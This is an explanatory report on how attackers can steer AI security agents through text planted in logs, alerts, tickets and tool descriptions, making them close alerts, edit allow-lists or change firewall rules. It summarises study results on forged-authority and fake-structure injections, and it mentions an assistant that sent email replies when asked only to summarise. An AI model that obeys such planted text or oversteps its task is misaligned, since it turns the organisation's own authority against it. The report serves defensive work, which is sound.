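# Unauthorised tool use and lateral movement through AI security agents

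## What a security agent is and how an attacker can use it

A security agent is a language model that reads an organisation's security data and can call tools that change its security settings. Companies now give such agents work that human analysts used to do alone, such as reading alerts, closing the harmless ones, adding entries to lists of trusted addresses and changing firewall rules. Some of the data the agent reads comes from outsiders, because security logs record what strangers have tried to do to a network. An attacker who gets a sentence into that data may be able to make the agent use its tools on the attacker's behalf, without stealing a password or breaking into the agent's own software. If this works, the agent makes an unauthorised tool call, and the resulting change can give the attacker access to more systems.

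### The security team and its tools

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that watches an organisation's computers for attacks and responds to them. It works from logs, the records that servers, firewalls and laptops make whenever somebody signs in, opens a connection or starts a program. Because these records are spread across many machines and formats, the team relies on a security information and event management (SIEM) system. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025), a government guide for practitioners, describes a SIEM as software that collects logs in one place, compares them with a baseline of normal activity and applies rules to flag what looks unusual.

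When a rule matches, the SIEM raises an alert. Most alerts do not correspond to real attacks, although *Explore Terms*, the glossary of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), defines an alert as notification of a specific attack. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) reports that analysts process tens of thousands of alerts a day and that only a negligible fraction are confirmed compromises, partly because the people who write detection rules aim for broad coverage. In a process called triage, a first-tier analyst either closes each alert or escalates it to a colleague for further investigation. Closing an alert changes nothing on the network, but a closed alert may get no further review, which can be enough for an intruder to stay undetected.

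NIST, the US standards institute, defines a firewall as a device or program that restricts traffic to or from a network. A firewall rule is an entry in its configuration that permits or refuses a given kind of traffic, such as traffic from a certain address. An allow-list names the addresses, programs or senders that security controls let through, and a blocklist names those they refuse. A company has good reason to put its own vulnerability scanner on an allow-list, because the scanner behaves much like an attacker and would otherwise set off alarms every day. Adding an attacker's address to the same list is a serious breach.

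Automated response is older than language models. Many SOCs run a security orchestration, automation and response (SOAR) platform, which follows prewritten playbooks to isolate a machine, block traffic or revoke credentials when a certain event occurs. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that a badly configured platform may mistake ordinary behaviour for an incident and disrupt the organisation's own services. Even so, a person has decided beforehand which event leads to which action, whereas a security agent chooses the action based on what it has read. This makes the agent useful in cases that nobody wrote a playbook for, but it also means that whoever wrote the text may be able to influence the choice.

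Some products already place a model on top of SIEM data. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026), a study of attacks through log content, names Microsoft Security Copilot and Google Security AI Workbench as examples. The model's level of authority matters. A model that only summarises incidents for an analyst cannot change a firewall. However, *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (2026) notes that a model connected to the SIEM's active-response engine can trigger containment directly. Practitioners vary in their enthusiasm. An analyst interviewed for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) had tried language models for triage and found them often too generic for customers' particular systems.

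### The agent's loop

A language model by itself only produces text. It becomes an agent when ordinary software around it, often called the harness, carries out some of that text as commands. *RAISED* (2026), a paper on making agents resist injected instructions, describes this setup formally. The agent starts with a system prompt (its standing instructions), a request and a list of tools. At each turn, it either calls a tool or writes a final answer.

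Take an alert about repeated failed logins on a mail server, all from one address. A security agent would handle it roughly as follows.

1. The harness puts the alert into the context, the body of text that the model receives as input, together with the system prompt and the tool menu.
2. The model produces a tool call, a short structured request that names a tool and its arguments. Here it might ask the SIEM for everything else that address did in the past day.
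3. The harness parses the request and executes it, using credentials that the organisation has issued to the agent.
4. The result returns to the context, and the model produces its next step from the longer text. It may run another search, close the alert, or ask for a firewall rule that blocks the address.

At turn $j$, the agent reads its context $c_j$, makes a tool call $a_j$ and receives an observation $o_j$. The next context $c_{j+1}$ is $c_j$ with $a_j$ and $o_j$ appended. In this simple form nothing is ever removed from the context, so a sentence in a search result from the second turn can still affect the tool call on the tenth. *RAISED* treats these observations as the only part of the context that comes from outside the agent's trust boundary. That is slightly too generous for a SOC, because the alert that starts the work may also contain an outsider's text, such as the user name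 entered in a failed login.

Changes happen only in step 3, when the harness uses real credentials to modify the firewall. The model never accesses the firewall directly. Unless someone has built a check at that step, the harness cannot determine why the model produced the request.

Tsegai and colleagues tested this loop on a large scale by replaying four days of recorded company logs through a working SIEM. They gave agents one alert at a time and let them search for evidence before deciding whether to dismiss or escalate it. Of the 1,247 alerts, 225 belonged to an attack. The researchers compared five common ways of organising the model's reasoning, and every one missed at least 40.4% of the attack alerts. Empty search results caused many of these misses. When an agent's searches for surrounding activity returned no records, four of the five designs dismissed at least 88% of the attack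 alerts. A redesign with a separate challenger and judge cut the misses to 3.1% but sent more alerts to human analysts. The test covers a single scenario, and 220 of its 225 attack alerts came from scans of web servers, so the percentages may not apply to other attacks. The test measured ordinary triage, so some of these agents dismissed real attacks even without planted text to influence them.

### Why a model cannot reliably tell data from instructions

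Older software has a comparable problem called SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database executes them. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries, which guarantee that the database engine never interprets the typed text as a command. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025) that no equivalent exists for language models. In David C's account, a model does not distinguish data from instructions and only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far.

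Developers try to separate the kinds of text a model reads by labelling them. The harness wraps each passage in a marker of its role, such as system, user or tool output, and training teaches the model to give the roles different weight. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) tests whether these labels determine which role a model internally assigns to a passage. The researchers wrapped identical web text in different role markers and trained a simple classifier, a "probe", to read the role from the model's internal activations. Since the text was the same each time, the probe could learn only the effect of the marker. When they applied the probe to a short conversation about gardening, a passage's style outweighed its label. Passages in the style of the model's own reasoning registered as reasoning with 85% probability under the correct markers, 83% with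 the markers removed, and 85% when the whole conversation was labelled as user text. This detailed test used one open model, gpt-oss-20b, but the researchers found the same pattern in others, and injections into agents succeeded more often when the probe showed more of this confusion.

Ignoring every instruction that arrives in data would not solve the problem, because some are legitimate. For example, a web service may require the agent to enter a confirmation code to complete its task. Hostile text also does not have to look like a command. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) describes an email that asks for a travel refund and adds that the department head has approved it. The approval is a factual claim, and whether the agent should trust it depends on whether it is true. A similar claim in a SOC would be a ticket note stating that a strange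 address belongs to an approved scanner. In the paper's tests, two detectors built to spot injected instructions were run on pairs of emails that differed only in one clause, a claim of authority. They scored between 0.43 and 0.59 AUROC, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

They draw an informal impossibility argument from this. An attacker can always supply a false context in which the forbidden action would be proper, and a defender who rejects all such claims will also reject the true ones. The argument assumes that the agent has no independent evidence when it decides. This is often true of an email assistant, but a SOC can sometimes provide such evidence by having the agent's software look up the approval in a register that outsiders cannot write to. This helps only with claims that a trustworthy record can settle, and many triage judgements cannot be settled that way.

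Training has made many models refuse crude attempts to control them through the text they read, but there is no guarantee that an attempt will fail. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls most current methods of separation best-effort heuristics and lists the separation itself as an open research problem, "if attainable".

### Direct and indirect prompt injection

Prompt injection, a term that dates from 2022, exploits this weakness. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user and types hostile text into the system to override the developer's instructions. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker has no access to the system and places the text in data that the model will later read while working for someone else. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the indirect form and demonstrated it against Microsoft's Bing Chat, where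 web page text invisible to the human reader affected the assistant reading the page.

Most attacks on security agents are indirect. The attacker's text is called the planted instruction, and the part of a log, alert or ticket that carries it is called an attacker-writable field. An office assistant can often do its job without opening a stranger's web page, but a security agent's job is to examine suspicious material. *Poisoning the Watchtower* treats these attacks as a separate subclass, in which the hostile content is inside the evidence that the model must analyse.

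### The confused deputy

Computer security had a term for misused authority, the "confused deputy", long before language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. A compiler there, a program that translates source code, kept usage statistics in a file in the system directory SYSX, so the operators gave it a licence to write anywhere in that directory. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the company's billing file, which was also in SYSX. Because the compiler held the licence, the operating system let it write to that file, and the billing records were lost.

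The compiler had authority to write to the billing file for another purpose, but the user did not. Hardy argues that the compiler ran with authority from two sources, its invoker and its own licence, and had no way to keep them apart. He proposed using capabilities, tokens that each identify a file and carry permission to write to it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of a name, so a user without one for the billing file could not make the compiler write there.

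Much of this applies to security agents. A security agent holds the organisation's authority and handles text from people who have none. When it acts on that text, the firewall receives a valid request from a valid account. Hardy also remarks that the compiler's code was correct when it was written and became wrong only when someone added the licence. Similarly, an agent that summarises hostile logs can at worst mislead an analyst, but if the same agent is given a tool that edits the allow-list, reading everything becomes a vulnerability, even though its instructions haven't changed.

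The analogy fails when deception is involved. The compiler did what its code prescribed. It wrote debugging output to the file named in the field meant for that name, and only the choice of file was wrong. With an agent, an outsider's text can change the action itself as well as its target. The text persuades the agent only in the sense that it makes a different tool call more likely. Hardy's remedy therefore covers only part of the problem. Narrow permissions can put a payroll server out of the agent's reach, but they cannot stop a misuse that looks just like the job. An agent whose work includes adding trusted addresses must have permission to add them, and an attacker can exploit that permission through planted text without the agent having any others.

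David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy" and advises designers to reduce the likelihood and impact of an attack, since they cannot rule it out. He endorses a rule of thumb from an online discussion that when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Strictly applied, this would leave a security agent with almost no power to change anything, because it routinely reads text written by attackers. A SOC that wants automatic response has to relax the rule in some places and should know which ones.

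### Three cases that are easy to confuse

This report covers outsiders who coerce a defender's own agent, whereas news about "AI attacks" often concerns something else. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, a brief from an industry body of AI developers, distinguishes attacks on agents that an organisation has deployed for benign purposes from criminals using agents to carry out attacks and from agents causing harm by accident.

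An attacker who runs their own agent starts with no authority in the victim's network and has to gain it like any other intruder. Ye and colleagues' 2026 laboratory experiments included a small part of such an attack, in which a model on the attacking side wrote the hostile text automatically. An agent can also exceed its authority with no outsider involved. In Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's 2026 tests, a user asked an email assistant only for a summary, but LLaMA-3.3-70B still sent a reply in 49.8% of trials with emails that made no false claim of authority.

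These three cases need different remedies. A defender needs ordinary intrusion protections against an attacker's own agent. Clearer instructions and better training may do a lot to reduce overreach, because nobody is trying to defeat them. They are likely to help less with a coerced agent, because the attacker can read about the defence and rewrite the text that manipulates the agent. A coerced change and a spontaneous one can also leave identical records, such as an entry showing that the agent's account added an address to the allow-list at a certain time. To tell them apart, an investigator needs the text that was in the model's context when it made the tool call.

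### Lateral movement and MITRE ATLAS

MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer systems, defines lateral movement as the techniques adversaries use to enter and control remote systems on a network, often passing through several machines and accounts to reach their target. Attackers may install their own remote-access tools, or they may use legitimate credentials and the tools already present, which can be harder to notice. A security agent is attractive for the second method because it already holds valid credentials and routinely changes access.

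MITRE ATLAS is the companion catalogue for attacks on AI systems, sorted by the attacker's aim and method. Defenders use it to give each attack step a common name, so they can compare incidents and see which steps their controls do not cover.

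## List the agent's privileged actions and what each would give an attacker

An attacker who influences what an agent reads can gain only what the agent is able to do, so securing an agent starts with listing its privileged actions. These are tool calls that need administrator rights and change who or what can access systems, or what the organisation detects. Microsoft's *Least privilege for AI agents* (2026) points out that no single person approves each step an agent takes across several systems, which makes the list more important.

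### Building the list

In this example, a company uses an agent to triage alerts from its web application firewall, a filter that inspects each request to its website. The agent runs on its own service account (an account for a program instead of a person) and has six tools: read alerts, look up an address, close an alert, add to the allow-list, change a firewall rule, and isolate a computer from the network. The attacker works from 203.0.113.7, an address from a range reserved for documentation.

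It is easy to see which four of these six tools change something, but harder to tell with commercial products. Google Cloud's *MCP Reference* lists the tools that Google's security platform offers to outside agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to software. One of them, `execute_manual_action`, runs actions from any other security products the customer has connected. Google's examples include blocking an address at a firewall and isolating a machine. According to the tool's description, the model should search the connected products for a suitable action before turning down an unfamiliar request. This one tool may therefore give an agent dozens of privileged actions, and more whenever somebody connects another product, so a useful list names each action separately.

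An agent can also cause actions that aren't in its list of tools. The built-in tools described in Google Cloud's *Triage alerts with the Triage Agent* only search for and analyse evidence, but Google Cloud's *Agentic Automation* explains how to connect that agent's verdict to a playbook. In its example, a confident "false positive" closes the alert, and a "true positive" leads to steps such as isolating a machine or blocking a user. An attacker who can change the verdict can therefore trigger the playbook's actions, even though the agent has no tool for them. Even the ability to comment can matter, because Google Cloud notes that a comment with a particular tag could start a playbook.

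Stored feedback belongs on the list for a similar reason. In Microsoft's example, an analyst tells the company's phishing agent that emails from a certain domain come from a training vendor and are not phishing unless the link leads to malware. The agent applies this feedback to later alerts, so the feedback works much like an allow-list entry written in prose. Administrators can choose who may give such feedback, and can edit or delete what the agent has stored.

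For each action, the list should record which account performs it, the broadest target it accepts, who must approve it, how to reverse it and who would notice if it were used wrongly.

### What an attacker gains from each action

The last column of this table is reasoning about who would come across the change, not a measurement.

| Action | What the attacker gains | How to undo it | How long it may go unnoticed |
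|---|---|---|---|
| Add an address to a firewall's allow-list | Requests from that address skip inspection | Delete the entry and search the logs for everything the address sent | Weeks or months, since nothing stops working |
| Change a firewall rule | A path to machines that outsiders could not reach | Restore the old rule and cut any open connections | Until the next rule review |
| Change a cloud security group (a cloud provider's firewall rules for a set of machines) | A path to every machine in the set | As for a firewall rule | Hours if a scanner checks cloud settings, otherwise months |
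| Change a DNS record (which ties a name, such as a website's, to an address) | Visitors or mail meant for the organisation | Restore the record, wait for cached copies to expire, revoke any certificate the attacker obtained | Hours for the main website, months for a disused name |
| Give an account more permissions | Valid access that resembles ordinary work | Remove the permissions and anything the account created with them | Until the next access review |
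| Close or downgrade an alert | Time to work before anyone investigates | Reopen the alert or restore its priority | Possibly for good, if nobody rereads closed alerts |
| Switch off a detection or a log source | Freedom to act unseen in whatever it covered | Switch it back on; the record of the gap may be lost | Days to months, because missing alerts look like a quiet week |
| Isolate a healthy machine | An outage, or a distracted security team | Reconnect the machine | Minutes if people depend on it |
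| Block real customers | Lost business for the victim | Remove the block | Minutes for a large group, days for a few people |

Reversing a firewall change does not remove an attacker who has already used it to get in. An hour of access may be enough to create an account or install a remote-access program, after which the attacker no longer needs the altered rule. An attacker who briefly controls a DNS record may also obtain a valid website certificate for the name and keep it after the owner repairs the record. This is possible because certificate authorities often verify ownership through a name's DNS records or by contacting the server those records point to.

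The effect of adding an address to an allow-list depends on which control reads the list. The reference lists in Google Cloud's *MCP Reference* feed detection rules. Any rule that uses one of these lists as an exception will ignore an address added to it, which can hide an attack but does not let traffic through a firewall. Google's sample call adds the range 203.0.113.0/24 to a list of trusted networks and describes it as a new office. Those 256 addresses include 203.0.113.7 because Google also took its example from the documentation range.

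The same tool replaces the whole list whenever it receives new entries. To add one address, an agent must send back all the others too, and any entry it omits is deleted. One call can therefore empty a list of known malicious addresses. To undo such a change, the defender needs a copy of the list from before the call.

### Closing alerts and switching off detections

Microsoft states that six of its Security Copilot agents take only actions that can be undone, such as changing an alert's status. An analyst can reset the status in seconds, but can't take back the time an intruder gained while the alert was closed. The alerts Microsoft lists for its Security Alert Triage Agent include possible disabling of security tools and accounts compromised after password guessing, so wrongly closing one could do much more harm than the word "reversible" suggests.

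Closing an alert can also hinder a response. According to Google Cloud, an agent can run manual actions only on open alerts, so anyone who wants to isolate the affected machine with a manual action has to reopen the alert or find another one.

Switching off a log source affects every alert that would have come from it. The Google tools can disable a feed, which keeps its configuration, or delete it, which Google warns is permanent. They can also deactivate a parser, which converts raw logs into the common format that detection rules use. Google warns that unparsed logs may be useless for searches and detection, but they may still arrive, so a check that only counts incoming data could miss the problem. Another tool adds log entries, so an attacker who got an agent to use it could plant false evidence for the next investigation.

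### Harm through the defences themselves

Isolation and blocking are dangerous defences when an outsider can influence the target, though makers often present them as the safe side of automation. An attacker might want an agent to isolate a payment server during a sale, or the machine that holds the backups shortly before a ransomware attack. Blocking an address can affect many people at once, because a mobile operator may route thousands of customers through the same one. The attacker doesn't need to plant an instruction, only to send hostile requests from a phone on that network and let the agent block the shared address.

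These actions are quickly noticed because people complain when their computers stop working, so the disruption is unlikely to last long. But an organisation that suffers a few such outages may switch off automatic response altogether, which also helps an attacker.

### Whose authority the agent uses

The list depends on whose rights the harness uses when it carries out a tool call. An agent can have its own identity or act with the rights of the person who asked. Some makers use both, even within one product family.

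In its chat form, Security Copilot uses what Microsoft calls on-behalf-of authentication, so it reaches security data with the signed-in user's rights. The Security Alert Triage Agent starts by itself when an alert appears, so it has no signed-in user whose rights it could use. An administrator instead assigns it either a new agent identity, which Microsoft recommends, or an existing user account, whose access and permissions it inherits. For cloud and identity alerts, the agent needs only two read permissions and the right to manage alerts. With a new identity limited to those permissions, it could wrongly close an alert but could not change a firewall. If somebody connects it to an administrator's account to save time, it inherits all of that administrator's permissions. Microsoft's *Deploy and Configure IRM Alert Triage Agent* adds that a separate identity reduces the damage if an attacker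 takes over the administrator's account.

Palo Alto Networks' *Manage agents* describes ready-made agents that have their own roles and may include actions a given user is not allowed to run, but the user's permissions limit what the agent carries out in that conversation. This prevents a junior analyst from using the agent to gain rights. It helps less when a senior administrator asks the agent to summarise a ticket that contains a planted instruction to change the firewall, because the administrator has permission to make that change.

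What an attacker could gain through Google's outside agents depends on how the customer sets up the connection. In a set-up example from Google, the program sends whatever default Google credentials it finds with its requests. Depending on where the program runs, these could belong to a service account with narrow permissions or to the developer who wrote it. Whoever makes the list should check which account is used, since a prompt telling the agent to stay within its role does not limit those credentials. Microsoft likewise argues that prompts cannot enforce permissions for its own tools, and recommends using identity systems to do so.

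The example company's agent uses its service account for everything, so its tool calls have the same rights whether a stranger's web request triggered the alert or an administrator forwarded it by hand.

### What current products can change, and what needs approval

CrowdStrike's *Agentic AI for the modern SOC* describes the most cautious default of the four makers compared here. Its Charlotte AI takes no automated response actions until a customer configures them, and its prebuilt agents only produce information, summaries and recommendations. Customers decide which actions run automatically and which wait for a person. CrowdStrike does not list the individual write actions there. A company executive named two, isolating compromised systems and opening incident tickets, in Security Boulevard's *CrowdStrike Charlotte AI Detection Triage Aims to Boost SOC Efficiency* (2025). A customer would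 need to get the full list from its own workflows.

Palo Alto Networks' *Manage actions* states that the product has more than 50 built-in actions, and that those which change systems are marked "sensitive", so a user has to approve them each time. Its examples are isolating a machine and revoking a user's access. FutureCIO's *Palo Alto Networks launches platform* also mentions a ready-made agent for controlling policy on firewalls from Palo Alto Networks and other makers. Palo Alto Networks' *Agentic Assistant security* promises that sensitive actions "never run automatically". However, customers can remove the mark from built-in actions and choose whether to mark actions they write themselves, so the promise covers only the actions currently marked. Administrators can check quickly which actions are unmarked by using the console's filter for non-sensitive actions.

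Microsoft's pages are harder to reconcile. They describe a triage agent that makes decisions without step-by-step human input and resolves the alerts it considers false alarms. Its phishing triage is generally available, while its triage of cloud and identity alerts is in preview. Yet the Security Copilot glossary says an agent's scoped actions "require an appropriate user or administrator approval". The two descriptions are consistent if an administrator's consent at set-up counts as approval, but the glossary doesn't specify whether approval is needed once or for every action. Microsoft does use consent at set-up as one form of approval. According to *Setup and Manage Security Copilot agents*, a Global Administrator must approve the permissions of a partner's agent that uses Microsoft tools and data before anyone can finish installing it.

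Two other Microsoft agents prepare changes. Microsoft states in its FAQ that the vulnerability agent assembles a group of machines to patch but does not apply the patches. The conditional access agent prepares a change to sign-in policy, and Microsoft does not specify in the FAQ who applies it. A company that uses this agent should find out, because sign-in policy controls access to almost everything else.

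Google offers the broadest documented set of write tools. Google Cloud's *MCP Reference* describes tools that close cases, replace lists, delete feeds and run response actions, and these descriptions mention no approval step. The only human review Google requests for these tools is of generated detection content, which it tells customers to treat as untrusted. Google Cloud explains that access permissions, filtering and audit logs apply to the tool server. The customer's own harness may also ask a person before it makes a call. TechInformed's *Google's SOC agent cuts alert review from 30 minutes to 60 seconds* quotes Google as keeping analysts in control of "critical, high-impact actions". That is reassuring for a product that has investigated more than 5 million alerts, but customers need to know which tools the phrase covers.

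Vendors' defaults also change between product versions, and a customer's administrator can override many of them, so the approval column in the list should come from the live configuration. This also applies to products from other vendors, including Cisco.

### Ranking the example agent's tools

The company needs to know which of its agent's tools to restrict first. A rough measure of exposure is

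$$E = n \times t$$

where $n$ is the number of servers that a change exposes to the attacker and $t$ is the number of hours until somebody reverses it. All the numbers that follow are invented.

If the agent adds 203.0.113.7 to the allow-list for one web server and an analyst removes the entry after 24 hours, the exposure is 24 server-hours. If the agent instead changes a firewall rule so that the address can reach 40 servers, and nobody notices until a review 90 days later, the exposure is 40 × 90 × 24 = 86,400 server-hours, or 3,600 times as much.

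Closing an alert can prolong the exposure another action creates, though it would score zero by itself because it exposes no server. In the first case, the analyst may have found the allow-list entry only because the change raised an alert. If that alert goes to the agent's queue and the agent closes it, the entry could also last until the 90-day review. Its exposure would then rise from 24 to 2,160 server-hours, and the extra 2,136 would be due to the closure.

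| Tool | Invented case | Server-hours of exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Change a firewall rule | 40 servers open for 90 days | 86,400 |
| Close an alert | Hides the allow-list entry until the 90-day review | 2,136 added |
| Add to the allow-list | One address, one server, 24 hours | 24 |
| Isolate a computer | One healthy computer offline for 8 hours | 0 (8 computer-hours of outage) |
| Look up an address | No setting changes | 0 |
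| Read alerts | No setting changes | 0 |

The ranking depends on the cases chosen. If the allow-list tool accepts entries that cover all 40 servers and never expire, its worst call also reaches 86,400. The ranking should therefore use the worst call each tool permits, which also shows how much a limit on servers or an expiry date would help.

Server-hours count a test server and a payroll server equally, and treat every hour as equally useful to an attacker, who may do most of the damage in the first one. The measure also ignores how hard the attack would be after the change, although a server that still requires a password is safer than one that doesn't. Nor does it count how many addresses are allowed in, so allowing 256 scores the same as allowing one. Outages need a separate scale, because the isolation tool scores zero for exposure even when it disconnects the computer that runs the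 company's payments. For that company, eight hours offline could cost more than an allow-list entry that nobody exploits.

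## Trace how an attacker's text reaches the agent

The list of privileged actions shows what an attacker could gain. The defender also needs a list of everything the agent reads, because an attack could start there, and needs to know who can choose the content of each input. LevelBlue's *Rogue AI Agents In Your SOCs and SIEMs*, a demonstration by the security company's SpiderLabs research team, recommends drawing the data flows on paper, from each source of text to the point where the model processes it.

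### Why a blocked attack still delivers its text

When a web application firewall blocks a request, it also records the request so that analysts can see what the sender attempted. The record usually includes the parts the sender wrote. That text reaches the SIEM and, if a rule matched, the agent, even though the request never reaches the website. Failed logins work the same way, because a server that refuses a password usually still logs the attempted username.

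The defence therefore delivers the attacker's text to the agent. *Poisoning the Watchtower* points out that this takes the attacker no extra effort, and that one request can carry both an attack and the words meant to hide it. The attacker in that study has no password and no access to the internal network, and knows only that some model will read the logs. Such an attacker may prefer a crude attack, because a request that matches no detection rule might never become an alert.

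Blocking the sender does not remove text already in the logs. *Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs* (Karanjai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) calls this "passive prompt injection" because the planted instruction sits in storage until someone asks a model about those logs. A record from last month can affect an investigation today if the agent's search returns it.

### Follow each input back to its writer

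A single log entry can contain data from several sources. In a web server's log, the server supplies the time and the status code, while the visitor's software supplies the requested URL and the User-Agent header, a label the browser uses to identify itself. An attacker can influence the source address by choosing which machine to connect from, but can't put a sentence in it.

The visitor's IP address also needs checking, because an attacker may be able to forge it. Many websites sit behind a proxy, a server that passes requests on, and read the visitor's address from a header called X-Forwarded-For. Unless the proxy overwrites that header, visitors can put any address they like in it, and an agent that trusts the header could block a bystander.

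Other security records offer similar openings:

- **DNS queries.** An organisation's DNS server may log every name its computers look up. Whoever owns a domain chooses the names under it, and can often cause a lookup by emailing a link, because mail filters commonly check the domains they find.
- **Email headers.** The sender writes the subject and the display name. The receiving server adds some headers of its own, which are more trustworthy.
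- **Error reports.** A program that fails on strange input often copies the input into its error message. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which crafted requests left misleading records of this general kind, and agents managing the computers then compromised their own systems.
- **Tickets.** Customers can usually open one by email, and a helpdesk worker may paste a stranger's message into an internal ticket without marking where it came from.
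- **Threat-intelligence feeds.** These lists of suspicious addresses and files come from a publisher, but some publishers accept reports and comments from the public.
- **Indexed documents.** If the agent can search the company wiki, everyone who can edit the wiki can write to the agent.

A field labelled "internal only" can still contain an attacker's text. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, treats command lines, program paths, code-change titles and the justifications people type for emergency access requests as attacker-writable. An outsider can't write to most of these fields directly, but an intruder who already controls a laptop or an employee's account can.

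An attacker's text can also arrive in tool descriptions. The model reads the description of every tool available to it, so a hostile description can affect how the agent uses its other tools. *Log-To-Leak* (2026) tested descriptions that induce an agent to send a record of its session to a logging tool the attacker controls. With GPT-4o and a set of GitHub tools, the attack succeeded 62.64% of the time. "Prompt sandwiching", a defence that repeats the trusted instruction after the untrusted text, lowered this only to 59.58%. The attack also worked in Cursor, a commercial code editor, running GPT-5.1, where the agent finished the user's task and then called the attacker's tool. The people to trace are the operators of the tool server and anyone who can change its descriptions after the company has approved them.

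Tool results often combine the organisation's data with an outsider's, and they can also contain the agent's own earlier words. Suppose the agent summarises a hostile log entry and saves the summary as a comment on the case. On its next run, it reads that comment as an internal note, and the outsider's claim appears to come from the organisation. To prevent this, the harness has to record where each passage came from and keep that record when it copies the text.

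### Check what actually arrives

Text that an attacker writes into a field may never reach the model, because the SIEM may shorten it, drop it or convert it into another form. Seymour's *Poisoning the SOC*, a poster for the DEF CON 34 security conference, catalogues the attacker-controlled fields that survive ingestion by a production SIEM, then tests whether text in each one reaches the agents and steers them. A defender can check which fields reach the model with little effort, by putting a unique, harmless word in each field of a test request and searching for those words in the text that the harness sends to the model.

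The test should include long entries, since a field that holds several pages gives an attacker much more room than one that holds twenty characters. Kerkhofs (2026), in *Log poisoning in AI agents*, found that OpenClaw, an AI assistant that connects to email, cloud services and local machines, copied two connection headers into its own log without cleaning them. This let an outsider insert nearly 15 KB of text, more than two thousand words of ordinary English. OpenClaw isn't a SOC product, but the finding shows that the agent's own log should be on the list of inputs.

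Search can also keep an attacker's text from reaching the model, because many products store logs in an index and give the model only the entries that seem most relevant to the question. Emerging Evaluations Project's *The blind sentinel* asked five small open models to summarise suspicious activity in logs. It planted text in the User-Agent field of one or more entries, meant to get an attacker's email address into the summary as the contact for further investigation. The attack succeeded in 362 of 2,250 runs, or 16.1%, and never when the search failed to return the planted entry. Some success rates were therefore low only because the model had not seen the text.

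The size of the collection also affected the attack's success. It succeeded in 60.4% of runs with ten log entries, one of them planted, but never with 50, although the search returned the planted entry every time. These models are much weaker than the ones in current products, so the percentages are a poor guide to how those products would perform. The effect of size is still a concern for triage, because an agent that searches for all activity from one suspicious address in the past day may get back only a few records, and the attacker will have written most of the free text in them.

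### The example agent's inputs

This table traces the main inputs of the example company's agent. The last column gives the tools each one could influence most directly.

| Input | Who can choose its content | Tools it could influence |
|---|---|---|
| Requested URL, User-Agent header, form contents | Anyone on the internet | Close an alert, add to the allow-list |
| Attempted username | Anyone who can reach the login page | Close an alert, add to the allow-list |
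| Visitor's address, from the connection | The attacker picks the machine but cannot add words | Look up an address, change a firewall rule |
| Visitor's address, from a forwarding header | Anyone, unless the proxy overwrites it | Change a firewall rule, possibly against a bystander |
| Name that the address lookup returns | Whoever controls the DNS records for that address | Add to the allow-list |
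| Notes on the alert | Employees, connected programs and the agent itself | All six |
| Name of the rule that matched | The firewall's maker and the company's administrators | Close an alert |
| Tool descriptions | Whoever runs the tool server | All six |

The context keeps everything the agent has read, so text from any row could in principle affect any later call. The first row deserves attention first because it gives people without an account a path to the tool that edits the allow-list.

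The table also helps to spot false confirmation, because two inputs that agree are independent evidence only if different people control them. Suppose a request from 203.0.113.7 claims that the address belongs to an approved scanner. The agent looks up the address in DNS and finds a name that a scanning company might use. This seems to confirm the claim, but the attacker may control the DNS records for that address and so may have written both the claim and the name.

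### Four kinds of planted text

The most detailed published measurements of planted text in security logs come from *Poisoning the Watchtower*, which Rohan Pandey and Archit Bhujang released in May 2026. They generated 200 artificial log entries per condition, 120 of them malicious, in the format of two public research datasets. The malicious entries recorded attacks such as SQL injection, password guessing and suspicious scanning. The researchers planted text in each malicious entry, in one randomly chosen field that an attacker could write to, and left the harmless entries unchanged. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, analysed the entries without tools.

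The study compared four kinds of text. A direct override tells the model to disregard its earlier instructions. A forged-authority message claims to come from someone such as the SOC's administrator, who has supposedly approved the activity. Fake structure imitates the format around the log, so that the entry seems to end early and a finished verdict seems to follow. Obfuscated text looks encoded.

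The model labelled each log entry, summarised it, or recommended a response. For labels, an attack succeeded if the model called a malicious entry benign. A summary counted as corrupted if the model accepted the planted instruction, left out the attack, or reached a benign conclusion that the log contradicted. A recommendation counted as corrupted if the model advised doing nothing or discouraged escalation.

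The researchers ran every combination of text and task without defences and then with three simple ones. Structured prompts put each field inside tags and label the contents as untrusted data. Filtering adds a program that replaces suspicious phrases before the model reads them. Constrained output uses the structured prompt without the filter and limits the answer to a fixed form, such as one of a few labels or prewritten sentences.

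| Planted text and task | No defence | Structured prompt | Filtering | Constrained output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forged authority, labels | 68% | 15% | 22% | 33% |
| Forged authority, summaries | 49% | 44% | 35% | 24% |
| Forged authority, recommendations | 34% | 11% | 21% | 20% |
| Fake structure, labels | 17% | 17% | 22% | 16% |
| Fake structure, summaries | 96% | 75% | 27% | 38% |
| Fake structure, recommendations | 39% | 37% | 8% | 10% |
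| Direct override, labels | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Direct override, summaries | 7% | 5% | 15% | 0% |
| Direct override, recommendations | 9% | 4% | 8% | 1% |

Obfuscated text had a 0% success rate throughout. Direct overrides corrupted up to 15% of summaries and 9% of recommendations, so a SOC that uses a model for those tasks can't ignore them. The paper's headline finding is that direct overrides are ineffective, but this is based on the fact that they never changed a label.

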